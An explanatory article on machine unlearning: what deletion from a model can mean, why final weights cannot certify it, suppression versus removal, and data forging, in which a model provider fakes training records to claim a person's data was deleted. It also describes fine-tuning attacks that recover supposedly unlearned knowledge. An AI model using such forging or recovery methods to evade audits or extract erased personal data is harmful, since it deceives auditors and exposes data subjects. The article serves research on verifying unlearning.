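# Why final weights cannot certify approximate unlearning, and what that implies about removing knowledge

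## What unlearning is meant to achieve and what can be checked

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen parts of its training data no longer affect it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, above all Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering models trained on the data as well as the stored records, though the legal question is still open. Researchers have since also used the term for removing dangerous knowledge, copyrighted books and artistic styles from models. In every case someone has to decide whether the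 removal worked, and the finished model may be the only evidence.

Suppose Marta Lind asks a company to delete her old profile page from its language model's training data. The page gives her phone number and date of birth. A club newsletter and an archived directory, both still in the training data, also give her phone number. Her date of birth appears only on the profile page.

### Weights, training and the two datasets

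A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a minibatch, which is a small sample of $b$ examples, uses a loss function $L$ to measure how badly the model predicts each one, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step as

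$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L(M_{w_t}(x_i), y_i)}{\partial w}$$

$w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $M_{w_t}(x_i)$ is the model's prediction on input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the text that follows it.

Each example affects the weights only as part of an average, and every later step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. Marta's page therefore has no separate entry in the weights that an engineer could find and delete. The starting weights and the order of the minibatches also depend on a random seed, so two runs on the same data end with somewhat different weights. A dataset and a training method together determine a distribution of possible models, and any finished model is one draw from it. A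 model's *final weights* are its parameter values alone, without any record of how training reached them.

Unlearning divides the training data $D$ into a *forget set* $F$, the examples to remove (here, Marta's page), and a *retain set* $R$, everything else, including the newsletter and the directory. *Exact unlearning* means retraining from scratch on $R$, or using a procedure that provably gives the same result. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes one such procedure, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines the models. To delete a page, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. SISA must be planned before training, so it can't be used on a model already trained without it. Full retraining works for any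 model whose data the developer still has, but for the largest models it is often too expensive to repeat for each request.

*Approximate unlearning* edits the trained model so that it resembles one retrained without the forget set. The simplest recipe, gradient ascent, reverses the sign in the update formula: the weights move in the direction that raises the loss on Marta's page. To protect the model's other abilities, a common variant named gradient difference minimises

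$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how heavily the retain set counts. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction whenever the input resembles the forget set. All three are gradient-based: they start from the trained weights and take further gradient steps, at a small fraction of the cost of retraining.

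### Three meanings of "the data were removed"

When a company tells Marta it has removed her page, it could mean that the page played no part in producing the model now in service. This claim, *non-use*, is about the model's history, and its truth depends on which examples the training program processed. Retraining on the retain set makes it true, but approximate unlearning cannot, because it edits weights that the page helped to shape. Duplicates complicate even non-use. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants his back, the builder could hand over the other friend's spare and leave the castle alone. If the newsletter had carried an exact copy of Marta's page, the company could be tempted to reason the same way and leave the model unchanged.

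The company could mean instead that its model is the kind of model retraining would have produced. This is *retrain equivalence*, and most formal definitions of unlearning rest on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the exact version as an equality of distributions:

$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F) \overset{d}{=} \Theta_R$$

The symbols $\Theta_D$ and $\Theta_R$ stand for the random models produced by training on $D$ and on $R$, and the sign between the two sides means "has the same probability distribution as". Approximate versions let the distributions differ by a chosen amount. For example, (ε, δ)-certified unlearning bounds the difference with a method borrowed from differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. Looser versions compare only how the models behave. Retrain equivalence in its distributional form is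 a property of an unlearning procedure, since a single model is only one draw from a distribution. It can also be hard to achieve. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a setting where gradient ascent cannot bring two models, trained on the same data in different orders, to the same retrained target.

In Marta's case, retrain equivalence requires different changes depending on what the other documents contain. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a memorisation score for this, which is the probability that a model trained with an example predicts it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Suppose 95% of models trained on all the data complete Marta's phone number, and 90% of models trained without her page do so too. The score is 0.05. For her date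 of birth, the figures might be 60% and almost zero, giving a score near 0.6. A correct unlearning procedure would then remove almost all of the model's ability to complete the date of birth, but barely change its ability to complete the phone number. If the page had contained only the phone number, leaving the model almost unchanged would have been nearly correct.

Experiments support this. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) whose second half a model could reproduce from the first. They deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and retrained from scratch, but the new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%, so most of the 40% came from near-duplicates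 and fragments the exact search had missed. The rest included predictable material such as counting sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test with 1,000 passages and a different model, which could also complete a significant fraction of text it had not seen verbatim.

If Marta wants the phone number gone as well, the forget set must also include the newsletter and the directory. Triantafillou and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They propose "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and keep "unlearning" for removing everything in the data that carries a concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues make a related distinction but use the term in the opposite way, reserving "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset. Neither definition determines how much the company should include in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues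 point out that a narrow forget set misses relevant material and a broad one destroys much that nobody asked to remove. They add that a retrained model may still reveal a person's health status by combining details in a user's prompt with patterns learned from similar people.

The remaining meaning of unlearning, and probably the one a worried person has in mind, is that nobody can get the information back out of the model. This is a claim about *recoverability* from particular weights under a class of attacks. In the ideal form that Deeb and Roger (2024) give in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different if Marta had been born a day later. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the true answer $Y$, which measures how far one helps to predict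 the other, should be zero. They restrict the definition to facts that nobody could practically guess. In practice, researchers attack a model and count the facts they recover, so every finding about recoverability is relative to an attack and a budget. The attack might be a prompt or *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training. It must not supply the missing fact, since almost any model can learn Marta's birthday from someone who states it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call forgetting "shallow" when its success is measured only at the current weights, without considering what an attacker could recover from nearby weights.

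These meanings can conflict. After honest retraining on the retain set, non-use and retrain equivalence both hold, yet anyone can still extract Marta's phone number. An aggressive edit that completely removed the number would satisfy her wish but fail the other two standards, because the page did shape the model and a retrained model would still have learned the number from the newsletter. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. By their definition, a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer from the documents that stay.

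### What a checker can hold

Xue and colleagues distinguish between the data owner who asks for deletion, the model provider who carries it out, and the auditor who decides whether it succeeded. The auditor's ability to decide this depends on what the provider hands over.

| The auditor holds | Non-use | Retrain equivalence | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | No | Similar behaviour only, and only with retrained models for comparison | Can expose a leak by prompting, cannot rule one out |
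| Final weights | No | Similarity to sample retrained models, not equality of distributions | Yes, for a stated attack and budget |
| Full training record | Only if no other data could have produced a matching record | No, since it describes a single run | Same as final weights |
| Control of the procedure | Yes | Yes, by proof, or approximately by repeated runs | Only by attacking the resulting weights |

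An auditor who sees only the model's outputs can refute a claim that a birthday is unrecoverable by getting the model to state it correctly once. The model's failure to state it is only weak evidence that the date is unrecoverable. Yoon and colleagues complain that many benchmarks count such failures as success, so a model trained to refuse every question about Marta would score well even where a retrained model would answer. TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious facts, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers used its questions and dropped the comparison. Auditors can also try *membership inference*, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training data. As Deeb and Roger note, this tests for the presence of an example, not a fact. The test could indicate that Marta's page was not in the training data while the model still recited her number.

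With the final weights, an auditor can fine-tune the model and inspect its internal activations, which makes much stronger recovery attacks possible. But the auditor can't tell from the weights alone how the model was trained. One reason is *forgeability*, meaning that another dataset can sometimes match a training record step by step, so the same weights fit a history with Marta's page and a history without it. Measuring how much the weights or activations changed during unlearning doesn't settle this either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found almost no structural change in most runs on TOFU, and judged that this could mean either that particular examples were correctly deleted or that the removal of a concept failed.

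A *training record* contains the weights saved along the way, the minibatches and the settings for each update. To check it, the auditor loads one set of saved weights, recomputes the next update from the listed minibatch, and checks whether the result is within a tolerance τ of the next saved weights. The tolerance cannot be zero, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so even an honest recomputation leaves a small *reproduction error*. A record that passes describes a plausible history, but Thudi and colleagues stress that it does not show which data the provider actually used. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. An auditor who controls the procedure, or has trustworthy evidence of its execution, can establish that Marta's page was never used in training, but learns nothing from this about what the newsletter added to the model.

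### Suppression and the dispute over gradient-based methods

In *suppression*, a model stops showing knowledge that an attacker can still recover from its weights. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) looked for this in 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. They located internal features tied to the supposedly forgotten class and adjusted them while the model was running, which restored much of the lost recognition with most methods. Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning unlearned language models on related facts brought back at least 88% of the original accuracy. Recovery does not always mean that unlearning failed, because the retain set may support the recovered fact, as it does Marta's phone number, so her date of birth is a better test.

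According to the *inherency position*, unlearning by gradient steps after training can only suppress knowledge, whatever objective it uses. The argument is that such training starts from a model that already contains the knowledge, and can change the model's behaviour without disturbing that knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model that had never seen the unwanted data, but it still relearned the material much faster than that model did. A randomly initialised network trained to match the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the model that had never seen the data. The paper concludes only that fine-tuning on outputs is probably insufficient, which is a narrower claim than the inherency position. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026),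 a survey, also stops short of that position, classifying most but not all gradient-based methods as suppression.

The rival position is that current methods are poorly targeted, and that better objectives or better-directed updates can remove knowledge. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, argue that existing methods edit features that the forget set shares with ordinary text and that fine-tuning easily restores. Their own method also uses gradients but avoids those features. After relearning attacks, its reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times larger than that of the best competing method. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly ties robustness to which weights move as well as how far. These gains are against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might undo them, but anyone defending a claim with "only" in it has to explain them.

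The theorems about final weights concern what an auditor can establish about a model's past, but this dispute is about what remains in the model now. Do those theorems show that gradient-based unlearning can only suppress knowledge, or only that "removal" needs a different definition?

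## How different datasets can lead to the same weights

Suppose an auditor receives a company's final weights, θ, and has to decide whether Marta's page was used to produce them, but training could have produced θ with or without the page. Any deterministic test the auditor runs on θ returns the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A randomised test that returns "removed" with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $p$ if the company used the page and $1-p$ if it did not, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time. More computing power would not help, because the test's input is the same in both cases.

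This is a fact about functions and doesn't depend on how neural networks work. The premise is harder to establish, because we would need to know whether such weights exist for real models and what a company would have to do to produce the second history. Knowledge is equally recoverable under either history, because identical weights contain identical knowledge.

### A model with one weight

A very small model shows both how the premise can hold and how it can fail. The model is a single number $w$, and training tries to bring it close to the numbers in the data. The loss on an example $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, whose slope is $w-y$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves $w$ halfway towards the average $\bar{y}$ of the current minibatch:

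$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.5\,(w_t - \bar{y}) = \frac{w_t + \bar{y}}{2}$$

Training starts at 0 and runs for three steps.

| Data | Minibatch at each step | $w$ after steps 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | All the data | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |
| {1, 3} | All the data | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |
| {1, 2} | All the data | 0.75, 1.125, 1.3125 |
| {1, 2} | Always {2} | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |
| {1, 2, 9} | All the data | 2, 3, 3.5 |

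If a model's only weight is the average of its training data, deleting the 2 from {1, 2, 3} leaves the weight at 2. Nobody can tell from the weight whether the company used the 2, but this does no harm because retraining without it gives the same model.

If the company deletes the 3 instead, honest retraining on all of {1, 2} heads towards 1.5 and reaches 1.3125 after three steps, rather than 1.75. But a company that wants to keep its old model can claim that it trained on the minibatch {2} at every step. The arithmetic is exactly right at each step, so the weight 1.75 is consistent with training both with and without the 3. Weights that a dataset can produce may still be very unlikely, though. If the company had drawn one number at random from {1, 2} at each step, it would have drawn the 2 three times in a row with probability 1/8, and a thousand times in a row with probability of about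 $10^{-301}$.

The trick fails with {1, 2, 9}, because no minibatch drawn from {1, 2} has an average above 2. A weight that starts at 0 and keeps moving halfway towards such averages never passes 2. If the final weight is 3.5, the company must have used a number larger than 2, and an auditor who knows that the original data were {1, 2, 9} can conclude that it was the 9. This conclusion still depends on the weight having started at 0. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that anyone can fake a training history by claiming that training began at the finished weights.

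### Forging a training record

The idea of swapping one minibatch for another came from research on sabotage. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) observed that a training step uses only the average over a minibatch, so it is hard to tell which examples the minibatch contained. They also observed that an attacker can approximate a chosen update by picking suitable ordinary examples. Two of them then worked with Thudi and colleagues to apply this to unlearning.

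Training records were meant to protect model owners against thieves. Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have the weights saved during training, and inventing a plausible sequence of them is hard. But a company that wants to dodge a deletion request ran the training itself and has the full record, so it only has to replace the minibatches that contained the unwanted page.

Thudi and colleagues start with a fixed set of initial weights $w_0$ and an update rule $g$, where $g(w_i, x_i)$ stands for the weights an auditor gets by recomputing one step from the saved weights $w_i$ with the minibatch $x_i$. A record is valid for a dataset $D$ at tolerance τ if all its minibatches come from $D$ and every step satisfies

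$$\lVert w_{i+1} - g(w_i, x_i) \rVert \le \tau$$

Write $H_D(\tau)$ for the set of all such records. A *forging map* from $D$ to another dataset $D'$ takes every record in $H_D(0)$ to a record in $H_{D'}(\tau)$, keeping the saved weights and changing the minibatches:

$$B: \{(w_i, x_i)\} \mapsto \{(w_i, \tilde{x}_i)\}$$

If such a map exists, $D'$ *forges* $D$. If maps exist in both directions, the two datasets are *forgeable*.

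The word "every" makes this a demanding definition. The dataset {1, 2} can match the record in which the company trained on all of {1, 2, 3}. It cannot exactly match a record whose first step uses the minibatch {3}, because that step goes to 1.5 and the best available substitute goes to 1. At a tolerance of 0.5, it can match every record made from {1, 2, 3}, including that one. To match every record made from {1, 2, 9}, it would need a tolerance of 3.5, which would make the check almost worthless.

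At a tolerance of zero, two datasets are forgeable exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights. If they are forgeable, a forging map leaves the weights unchanged, so every sequence produced with $D$ can also be produced with $D'$, and the reverse map gives the converse. If the two sets of weight sequences are the same, a forging map can replace each run on $D$ with a run of minibatches from $D'$ that produces the same sequence. Datasets therefore fall into classes, and an exact record of weights is not enough to distinguish members of the same class. The numbers {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3} belong to the same class if the company may use minibatches of any size and repeat examples within them, since both can then produce every rational average from 1 to 3. Thudi and colleagues say that this theorem adds little to their case about unlearning.

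When the tolerance is above zero, datasets no longer sort into classes, because errors can add up. In the toy model, {1} forges {1, 2} at a tolerance of 0.5, and {1, 2} forges {1, 2, 3} at 0.5, but {1} forges {1, 2, 3} only at 1. A positive tolerance also weakens the link with the argument about θ. The auditor restarts from the saved weights at every step, so small errors don't build up during the check. If the company trained on the substitute minibatches from the beginning, it would drift away from the saved weights and might end at different weights. The drift can stay small for well-behaved losses with a single minimum. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves a bound on it for such losses, under conditions on the step sizes and the replacement data, but deep networks do not have such losses. A forged record at τ > 0 therefore shows only that θ passes a check for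 a history without the page, not that training without the page leads to θ.

Forging is easiest when the data contain near-copies. If moving an example by a distance $r$ changes its update by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$, then any example within $\tau/L$ of Marta's page can replace it. A very large and varied dataset may also contain a match for almost any update. Neither approach helps with an unusual page in an ordinary dataset, so the paper uses averaging for that case.

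### Why large minibatches help the forger

Suppose someone draws $D$ and $D'$ independently from the same source and sorts each into minibatches of $b$ examples. Fix the current weights $w$. Updates computed from single examples scatter around some mean μ. Let σ² be their total variance, which is the variance of each updated weight, summed over all the weights in the model. Thudi and colleagues use the largest value of σ² found anywhere along the records of $D$. An average of $b$ independent updates, written $g(w, \hat{x})$ for a minibatch $\hat{x}$, has the same mean but a total variance of only $\sigma^2/b$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

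$$P\big(\lVert g(w,\hat{x}) - \mu \rVert \ge \tau\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}$$

Call the right-hand side $q$. The original minibatch lands within τ of the mean with probability at least $1-q$. The substitute dataset $D'$ contains $n$ minibatches, and the chance that all of them miss is at most $q^n$. When the original and one of the substitutes both land within τ of μ, they are within 2τ of each other. One step therefore has a match with probability at least $(1-q)(1-q^n)$. If the longest record has $m$ steps and $D$ has α valid records at zero tolerance, multiplying over all of them gives the theorem. The probability that $D'$ forges $D$ within 2τ is at least

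$$\left(\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}\right)\left(1-\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}\right)^{n}\right)\right)^{m\alpha}$$

The multiplication treats the steps as independent, although they all draw on the same $D'$. Adding the chances of failure instead avoids this assumption and gives nearly the same result when the bound is close to 1. The argument also treats each minibatch as fresh, which is harder to fix. When training makes several passes through the data, the current weights already depend on the examples being reused.

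With the other quantities fixed, the bound approaches 1 as $b$ grows, for any tolerance above zero, but the $b$ needed to get close to 1 can be very large. Consider an example with σ² = 1, τ = 0.01, a single record of 1,000 steps (so $m$ = 1,000 and α = 1) and enough substitute minibatches to make the term with the exponent $n$ negligible. At a minibatch size of one million, $q$ is 0.01 and the bound is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. At one billion, $q$ is 0.00001 and the bound is about 0.99. Below ten thousand, the bound is uninformative. For comparison, the paper's experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

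The figure of 0.00004 is only a lower bound on the chance of success, and usually a very loose one, because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. If the model had one weight and its updates followed a normal distribution with variance 1, the average over a million examples would have a standard deviation of 0.001. An error of 0.01 would then be ten standard deviations from the mean, with a probability of around $10^{-23}$, and a forger would almost certainly match all 1,000 steps. Updates also scale with the learning rate, so σ² scales with its square, and a learning rate ten times smaller helps the forger as much as a minibatch a hundred times larger.

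The number of records, α, is the main obstacle to forging a whole dataset in the sense of the definition. If a company may choose any of 100 minibatches at each of 1,000 steps, there are $100^{1000}$ possible records, and the bound becomes useful only for minibatches of more than $10^{2000}$ examples. But a company that wants to evade one request only needs to alter the record it has, so it doesn't need a map for every record it might have produced.

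The company also doesn't have to replace whole minibatches. After deleting one page, it still has all the other examples and can swap one of them in. If Δ is the largest distance between any two single-example updates, the swap changes the step by at most $\Delta/b$, where $b$ is the minibatch size. In the toy model, replacing a 9 with a 2 shifts the step by about 1.17 in a minibatch of three numbers, but by 0.0035 in a minibatch of 1,000. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, describe the lone example as "drowned out" by the others. This calculation is closer to Marta's case than the theorem is, because it requires no assumptions about the source of the data and no new dataset. Whether the remaining error is small enough to pass a careful check has to be measured, and Suliman and colleagues dispute the early results.

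Thudi and colleagues note that this sounds good for privacy, because a record is easy to forge when the run behind it was "very average", and such a run seems to reveal little about any particular example. They compare the effect with differential privacy, but point out that whatever protection there is comes from the natural variation in the data, not from added noise.

This is partly right, and it makes forgery less worrying. If Marta's page made no difference to the model, a false claim to have deleted it would do her little harm beyond the lie itself. But being able to forge each step doesn't show that the page made no difference overall. If the page shifts a weight by 0.001 at every step, always in the same direction, each step would pass a check with a tolerance of 0.01. After a thousand steps, though, the weight will have moved by 1 if nothing offsets the shifts. A model could learn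 a date of birth through many such small shifts, none of them conspicuous in the record.

### Does it follow that unlearning is not well-defined?

Another theorem assumes that a company can choose its minibatch size and draw new examples from the source indefinitely, and that the source has zero probability of producing any particular example. Under these assumptions, for every τ above zero and almost every dataset $D$, some finite dataset $\tilde{D}$ contains $D$ and can be forged by another finite dataset that shares no examples with $\tilde{D}$. From this, Thudi and colleagues draw their main conclusion, that unlearning with minibatch training "is not well-defined" over training records and therefore not over models either.

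However, the theorem is about $\tilde{D}$, and the company trained on $D$. With {1, 2, 9}, the auditor could see that the 9 had been used. The theorem provides a much larger dataset that contains 1, 2 and 9, and whose huge minibatches all have nearly the same average. Another such dataset could imitate it, but that doesn't help a company whose dataset was {1, 2, 9}. The paper anticipates this objection and argues that one bad case is enough, since a definition that fails for some finite datasets is not well-defined over finite datasets in general. This is correct for universal definitions, but a test could still give reliable verdicts on some datasets and no verdict on others.

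The zero-probability assumption suits continuous measurements better than text or digital images. Suliman and colleagues point out that only finitely many images exist once pixel values are discrete. Web text poses a more practical problem, because someone who keeps sampling will sooner or later draw another copy of a popular page. Two collections that share no document can also easily share a phone number, as Marta's page and the club newsletter do.

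The proof also needs a tolerance above zero. Thudi and colleagues assume one because of reproduction error, which arises because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds up a long sum, and that order varies between chips. This assumption matched practice in 2021 but is becoming less accurate. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with about 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every sum, so anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip or an Apple chip and get the same bits. *CertiSum* (2026) keeps training identical across AMD and NVIDIA hardware and across different ways of dividing the work, often running faster than a standard 16-bit format. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made a frontier-scale training system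 deterministic from end to end. An auditor can set τ to zero for a model trained in this way.

For a fully connected network that sorts inputs into classes, Suliman and colleagues prove that no two different examples give the same gradient when the minibatch holds one example, so a forger cannot swap one for another with zero error. Larger minibatches can have exact matches. If $d$ is the number of input values, $d_1$ the width of the first hidden layer and $b$ the number of examples in the minibatch, infinitely many other minibatches give exactly the same gradient whenever $db > d_1(d+b)$. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and a first layer of 100 units, this condition holds for any minibatch of 115 images or more. It never holds if the first layer is at least as wide as the input, but exact matches might still exist in that case because the condition is sufficient and has not been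 shown to be necessary.

But these solutions are arbitrary real numbers, and none is guaranteed to be a valid image with whole-number pixel values. The paper conjectures that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. Baluta, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describes a test that can show that a given step has no such collision. At zero tolerance, the existence theorem no longer applies, and the remaining possibilities are duplicates, coincidences like {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3}, and differences so small that rounding erases them. Thudi and colleagues mention rounding when they equate arbitrarily similar weights with identical ones in finite storage, but it would have to erase the difference in every weight at every step.

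The company's freedom to choose its minibatches matters just as much. Under the definition, a valid record can use the data in any order, as the authors acknowledge. Ordinary training is supposed to draw minibatches at random, although Shumailov and colleagues found that people rarely test or enforce this. An auditor who did enforce it would reject the record in which the minibatch is {2} a thousand times in a row. Choi and colleagues build their checks on this idea. They require that a trainer be unable to find a second dataset that would yield the same weights through honest training, so they have the trainer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

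The system behind OPEN-1B shows how strict such a rule can be. The seed and the list of source files determine the order of all the documents, and the software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. Leaving out one document therefore shifts the text in the windows that follow. A company that claimed to have trained this way without Marta's page would have to present the different minibatches that the rule determines from that point on, so swapping a single example would no longer work.

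Thudi and colleagues expected such replies and thought it difficult, "though we will not claim impossible", to constrain training tightly enough to rule out every forged record. For example, forbidding changes to a record would not stop a company from writing a new one. Choi and colleagues concede that their low-compute checks will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. A deletion request from one person creates that kind of difference.

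The theorem shows that a training record checked with a positive tolerance, and with no rule about minibatches, cannot in general establish what the company trained on. The theorem does not cover records that must match exactly and follow a fixed order. Neither requirement helps an auditor who has only the final weights, because there is no record to check.

### Collisions without chosen minibatches

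The opening argument's premise, that different datasets can lead to the same final weights, doesn't depend on a dishonest company or on tolerances. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, look at standard learning rules, most of which make no random choices. One rule returns the smallest number labelled positive. It returns 4 whether the positive numbers are 4 and 6 or 4 and 9. If the 4 is deleted, retraining gives 6 in the first case and 9 in the second.

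A method that receives only the trained model and the forget set, roughly as gradient ascent does without retained data, gets the same input in both cases: the model 4 and the request to delete 4. It must therefore produce the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, which cannot be close to both 6 and 9. Radić and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on ε, the statistical distance between unlearning and retraining, measured by Rényi divergence. If $N$ datasets give the same model but need clearly different models after the same deletion, then ε must be at least about $\log N$, provided that the method reliably leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. The proof uses the fact that the method has a single output distribution across $N$ separate regions, so at least one region receives no more than $1/N$ of the probability, while retraining for the corresponding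 dataset puts almost all of its probability there.

For a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, no finite ε works for all datasets and deletion requests, even if each request concerns only one example. For ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line or plane to data, there is a family of datasets for which the fitted coefficients are all zero, so the coefficients contain no information about which dataset in the family produced them.

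Other rules cause no trouble because the trained model keeps the information that a later deletion will need. If a company knows that its model is the average of three numbers, and that the average is 2, it can delete a 3 without looking at the other numbers, because the new average is $(3 \times 2 - 3)/2 = 1.5$. For the rule that returns the smallest positive number, however, Radić and colleagues show that supporting deletions of up to $m$ examples requires storing on the order of $m$ times as much information about the data as the ordinary model does.

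These results don't restrict a company that still has its retain set, since it can look up what the model has forgotten. They also don't settle the matter for large neural networks. Such networks memorise much of their training data, and the paper leaves open whether they do so in a form that unlearning could use. The results still add to the case against relying on final weights. Two companies could have identical models and receive identical deletion requests, yet be obliged to produce different models afterwards. An auditor who knew the old weights and the forget set could not say which new weights were right without also knowing what else had been in the data.

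### "Unlearning" without changing the model

The most quoted claim in Thudi and colleagues' 2022 USENIX Security paper is that one could unlearn "without modifying the model at all". They were criticizing a definition of success common at the time, under which an edited model has unlearned the page if its weights are close to those of a model that never saw it. *Unrolling SGD* (2021), an earlier paper that Thudi and Papernot wrote with two colleagues, measured unlearning by the distance between the edited weights and the retrained ones. Researchers still use this approach despite the criticism. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes "parameter indistinguishability" from a retrained model its central concept, and Xue and colleagues list checks that compare parameters against a threshold as one of the two main families of verification.

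Suppose the company can forge a record that uses only the retain set and ends at θ, the weights it already has. By the definition, θ is then a model that could be obtained without Marta's page, so its distance from such a model is zero. The company has met the standard without doing anything. But training on her page also produced θ, so the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned, and the paper concludes that the definition contradicts itself.

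The objection holds wherever forgery succeeds if the definition of unlearning requires only that *some* run on the retain set could end at θ. It has less force if the definition specifies which run. In the toy model, the company that keeps 1.75 after deleting the 3 can point to a possible run that chose {2} at every step. If the auditor had specified beforehand that retraining means using all the retained data at each step, the company's 1.75 would be compared with 1.3125, and the company would fail.

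Much the same applies to definitions that compare distributions of models, such as exact retrain equivalence. Thudi and colleagues show that, given a forging map, one can choose how often to sample each substitute sequence so that training on $D'$ yields the same distribution of weights as training on $D$. The construction is valid, but it requires a special sampling rule built from knowledge of the original run. For {1, 2}, the rule would be "always pick 2". Under the ordinary rule, in which each number is equally likely, the two distributions differ, so retrain equivalence still distinguishes training on $D'$ from training on $D$.

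So a definition of unlearning has to include the training procedure, down to how it selects minibatches. Unlearning is then well-defined, but nobody can confirm it by inspecting one set of weights. This is close to the algorithmic definition that Thudi and colleagues favour, despite the stronger wording elsewhere in their paper. They require any company that claims to have unlearned to have a procedure that can remove an example's effect, and to provide auditable evidence that it carried out that procedure. They compare this to differential privacy, whose inventors found that they could not guarantee privacy by examining a released result and had to reason about the method that produced it. Methods with a formal (ε, δ) certificate meet both requirements, provided somebody checks that the company ran the certified algorithm.

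They suggest using verifiable computation for that check, meaning cryptographic or similar evidence that a program ran as described, but they see a weakness in it. A company could use the old record to work out which substitute minibatches it needs, and then actually train on them. Every step would be genuine, and none of the minibatches would contain Marta's page, even though the company had used that page to choose them. To rule this out, they say, an auditor would also need to control where the data came from and what information the company was allowed to use in selecting the minibatches.

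## How closely a training record can be matched without the deleted data

A company that swaps Marta's page out of its training record usually leaves an error at every step it alters, because the substitute minibatch rarely produces exactly the same update. This *matching error* is the distance between the next weights in the record and the weights an auditor gets by recomputing the step with the substitute. Honest records also contain errors from hardware and rounding. A forged record is convincing only if an auditor can't tell the two kinds of error apart, and several groups disagreed from 2021 onwards about how feasible that is.

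### The first measurements

Thudi and colleagues tested their theory on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST digits. They chose an example to delete and a training step that had used it, then searched random minibatches of other examples for the one that gave the closest update. In 100 trials with minibatches of 1,000, the matching error was always near $10^{-6}$. Using a larger pool of examples or refining the best minibatch one example at a time made little difference. Increasing the minibatch size $b$ to 1,000 had a much larger effect, reducing the error by several orders of magnitude, roughly in proportion to $1/b$.

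They then drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 digits, and the error still stayed below $10^{-4}$. If an auditor accepted errors of that size, a company could claim that nearly all of its dataset was never used in training.

An error of $10^{-6}$ is small only if honest recomputation produces errors about as large. Thudi and colleagues call these results practical because the errors are several orders of magnitude below 1, which is not a meaningful threshold here. They measured the errors before adding any hardware noise. They left the right tolerance as an open research question and expected an arms race between better forgeries and better checks.

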